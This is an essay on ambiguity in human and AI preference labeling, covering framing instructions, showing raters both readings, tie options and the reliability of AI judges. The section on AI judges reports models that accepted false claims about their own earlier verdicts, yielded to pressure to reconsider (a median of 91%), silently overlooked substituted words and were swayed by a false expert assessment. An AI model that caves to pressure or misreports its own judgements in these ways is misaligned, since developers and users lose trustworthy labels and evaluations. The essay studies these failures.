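In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 posts for hate speech. The first group gave their own opinions, and their agreement was 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and their agreement was 0.15. The second group's higher agreement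 evidently came from the detailed guidelines, which got people to apply a belief someone else had specified, rather than from the more objective-sounding question.

Whether that improves preference labels depends on the users. Suppose the instructions for the Kanye pair define a reply without a verdict as balanced, and 95% of raters therefore read it that way. In the numerical model, 91% of raters then choose the neutral reply, and any two raters agree 83% of the time. The table compares these raters with raters who have no such instruction and read the reply as users do. A label "matches" when it agrees with the preference of a user picked at random.

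| Users who find the reply balanced | Agreement between raters, without → with the instruction | Labels that match a user's preference, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% → 83% | 66% → 73% |
| 30% | 54% → 83% | 54% → 38% |

The instruction improves the labels for the first set of users. For the second, it raises agreement by 29 points but makes the labels worse, because it imposes a frame that most of those users don't share. A developer who checked only agreement would think the instruction had worked in both cases.

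Developers have to settle some ambiguities, and *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a careful way to do it. Workers look for examples that the instructions leave unclear, the person who commissioned the work decides how to label them, and the decisions go into the instructions. In two of the tasks, the majority of nine workers had been wrong about the ambiguous examples by that person's standard. The decisions may still not suit the eventual users, but they are deliberate and written down, so the developer can check them with users.

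### Showing raters both readings

A developer could show raters both readings of an ambiguous response instead of choosing one for them. No published experiment appears to have done this with raters of chatbot replies. The closest is in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), where nine online workers judged how one sentence relates to another when one of the two is ambiguous.

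"I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news. Two of nine workers thought it contradicted the sentence "The cat was not hit by a car", and seven thought it left the matter open. The workers then saw both meanings written out, along with a decoy, marked which were possible interpretations, and judged each version separately. All nine agreed that the worry left the matter open and that the bad news was a contradiction. Across all the items, agreement rose from 0.12 for the ambiguous sentences to 0.67 for the separate meanings, on a scale where 0 is chance.

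On average, 93.7% of the workers accepted every genuine meaning. People can evidently recognize a second meaning when someone points it out, even if, like most of Anderson and colleagues' students, they might never have thought of it themselves. But the workers were lenient, and also accepted 46.7% of the decoys, which were rough paraphrases produced by machine translation.

Agreement rose because the workers answered two clear questions instead of one unclear one. For the Kanye reply, raters would likewise need to make two choices, one assuming the reply is balanced and one assuming it is evasive. If they saw both readings but made only one choice, they would still have to decide which reading mattered. With two choices, each label would belong to a stated reading, so a heading could no longer flip it by changing the reading. The developer would still need to know how many users read the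 reply each way, but could find out by asking them.

This method requires someone to notice both readings first, and it doubles the number of choices. It would therefore suit a small set of disputed pairs better than a whole dataset.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, 2024) applies a similar idea to ambiguous requests. It simulates how the conversation would continue under each interpretation and bases the preference label on the results, so a clarifying question can be preferred to an answer that guesses what the user meant. Compared with standard labeling, this method improved a score for covering the answers to the different interpretations by 5%. Because the simulations replaced raters, the result doesn't show how people would choose after seeing both interpretations.

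### Strength of preference, ties and "it depends"

Recording how strongly a rater prefers a reply takes little effort, and strong preferences were somewhat steadier than slight ones in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest. But strength ratings won't reveal a framing flip, because a rater who sees only one reading can strongly prefer the neutral reply under one heading while another rater strongly prefers the verdict under the other heading.

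Letting raters record a tie gives more information about weak preferences than making them pick a winner. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models. Ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs. Developers who discard ties will therefore overestimate how clearly people prefer one model to another.

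A tie is the wrong label, though, when a rater would strongly prefer one reply under one reading and the other under a different reading. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could also choose "both bad / cannot judge", but that option covers broken and wrong replies as well as unclear ones. The paper doesn't test how the option affected the labels.

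In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that if raters must choose one answer and the form has no separate option such as "maybe", the labels can't reveal how many raters would have accepted more than one answer, even if nobody makes mistakes. In their simulations of choosing an AI judge, one rating per item with such an option was as useful as three without it.

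They also reanalyzed a dataset of online comments in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" can't be told apart. If 30% of the people in that combined category would also have accepted "toxic", the usual check against human labels would select an AI judge that makes the same filtering decisions as people 55% of the time, even though another of the five judges would do so 84% of the time. The 30% is an assumption that nobody checked with the raters.

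The case for an "it depends" option therefore rests on theory and simulation. No study appears to have tested whether raters of chatbot replies would use it for ambiguous pairs or merely when tired. Raters who notice only one reading would have no reason to use it, so it would probably work best after they had seen both readings.

### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

AI judges can also be misled about which reply they chose, though most of those tested rarely were. Wu tested fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 pairs of replies, using a version of the swap that had fooled human raters. After each model chose a reply and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that one better. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

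Each model could check what it had chosen because its first answer was still in the conversation. Wu then had the models begin by giving only a choice, without reasons. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The choice was enough to contradict the false statement, so these four models seem to have relied on their written reasons to notice it. Six models caught nearly every false statement with or without reasons.

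Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the message described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91% across the 13 models with usable results. Wu also reports that models gave up weak preferences more easily. But the experiment counted a preference as weak when it disagreed with the human label, which doesn't measure how sure the model was.

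These percentages aren't error rates for AI labels, because developers don't normally misinform a judge about its own choice. They are more relevant when earlier verdicts stay in the conversation. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that this can happen when a judge scores a revised text with the earlier score still attached.

Nobody appears to have repeated Wu's test on the newest models. The closest recent result comes from the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which replaced a word in the output of 19 models. No model mentioned the substitution in more than 1.3% of its replies, although the models' own word predictions reflected the change in every case. A single word is easier to overlook than a reversed verdict, and at least some of the models were old.

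AI judges give consistent verdicts when a comparison is repeated, but repeating it in the same order doesn't show whether the order of the replies affects the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gave judges the same comparisons more than once and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.98 on both test sets, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.96 and 0.97. Swapping the order of the replies changed their verdicts in only 2% to 4% of cases. Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, was just as repeatable, at 0.98 or above, but swapping the order changed its verdict in 19% of cases on one test set and 37% on the other.

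The wording of the instructions can matter too. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that rewording them without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. The experiment used only ten questions, two small older models and replies of similar quality, so the rate for current judges could be much lower.

Judges that can inspect the evidence themselves can still be swayed by framing. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows. The judge that had first seen a false assessment from a supposed expert scored the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

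The most recent evidence concerns ambiguous criteria. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, 200 pairs of replies, each in both orders. Each reply was better on some criterion, and the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria, so neither reply was the clear winner. The model still picked one in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state what it had assumed. When instructed to withhold a verdict if the criteria conflicted, it did so every time.

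However, a precise rule didn't ensure that the model saw the same conflicts between criteria as human raters. Another test used 23 pairs of replies from MultiPref on which all four human raters had found the same conflict. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1-sol declared a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. In all 16, it followed the rule correctly given its own criterion scores, which showed no conflict.

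An AI judge can therefore be consistent because it keeps applying one interpretation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that includes terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions interpret differently. Human raters who interpret the term differently will disagree, which alerts the developer, but a single AI judge has to pick one meaning and may apply it to a million replies.

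AI judges could still help detect the problem. At less than a cent per judgement, a developer could have them judge every pair under several headings, then send human raters the pairs whose verdicts change. This would probably miss some pairs on which human verdicts would change, because people and AI judges don't always respond to a frame in the same way, as Malaviya and colleagues found when they added context.
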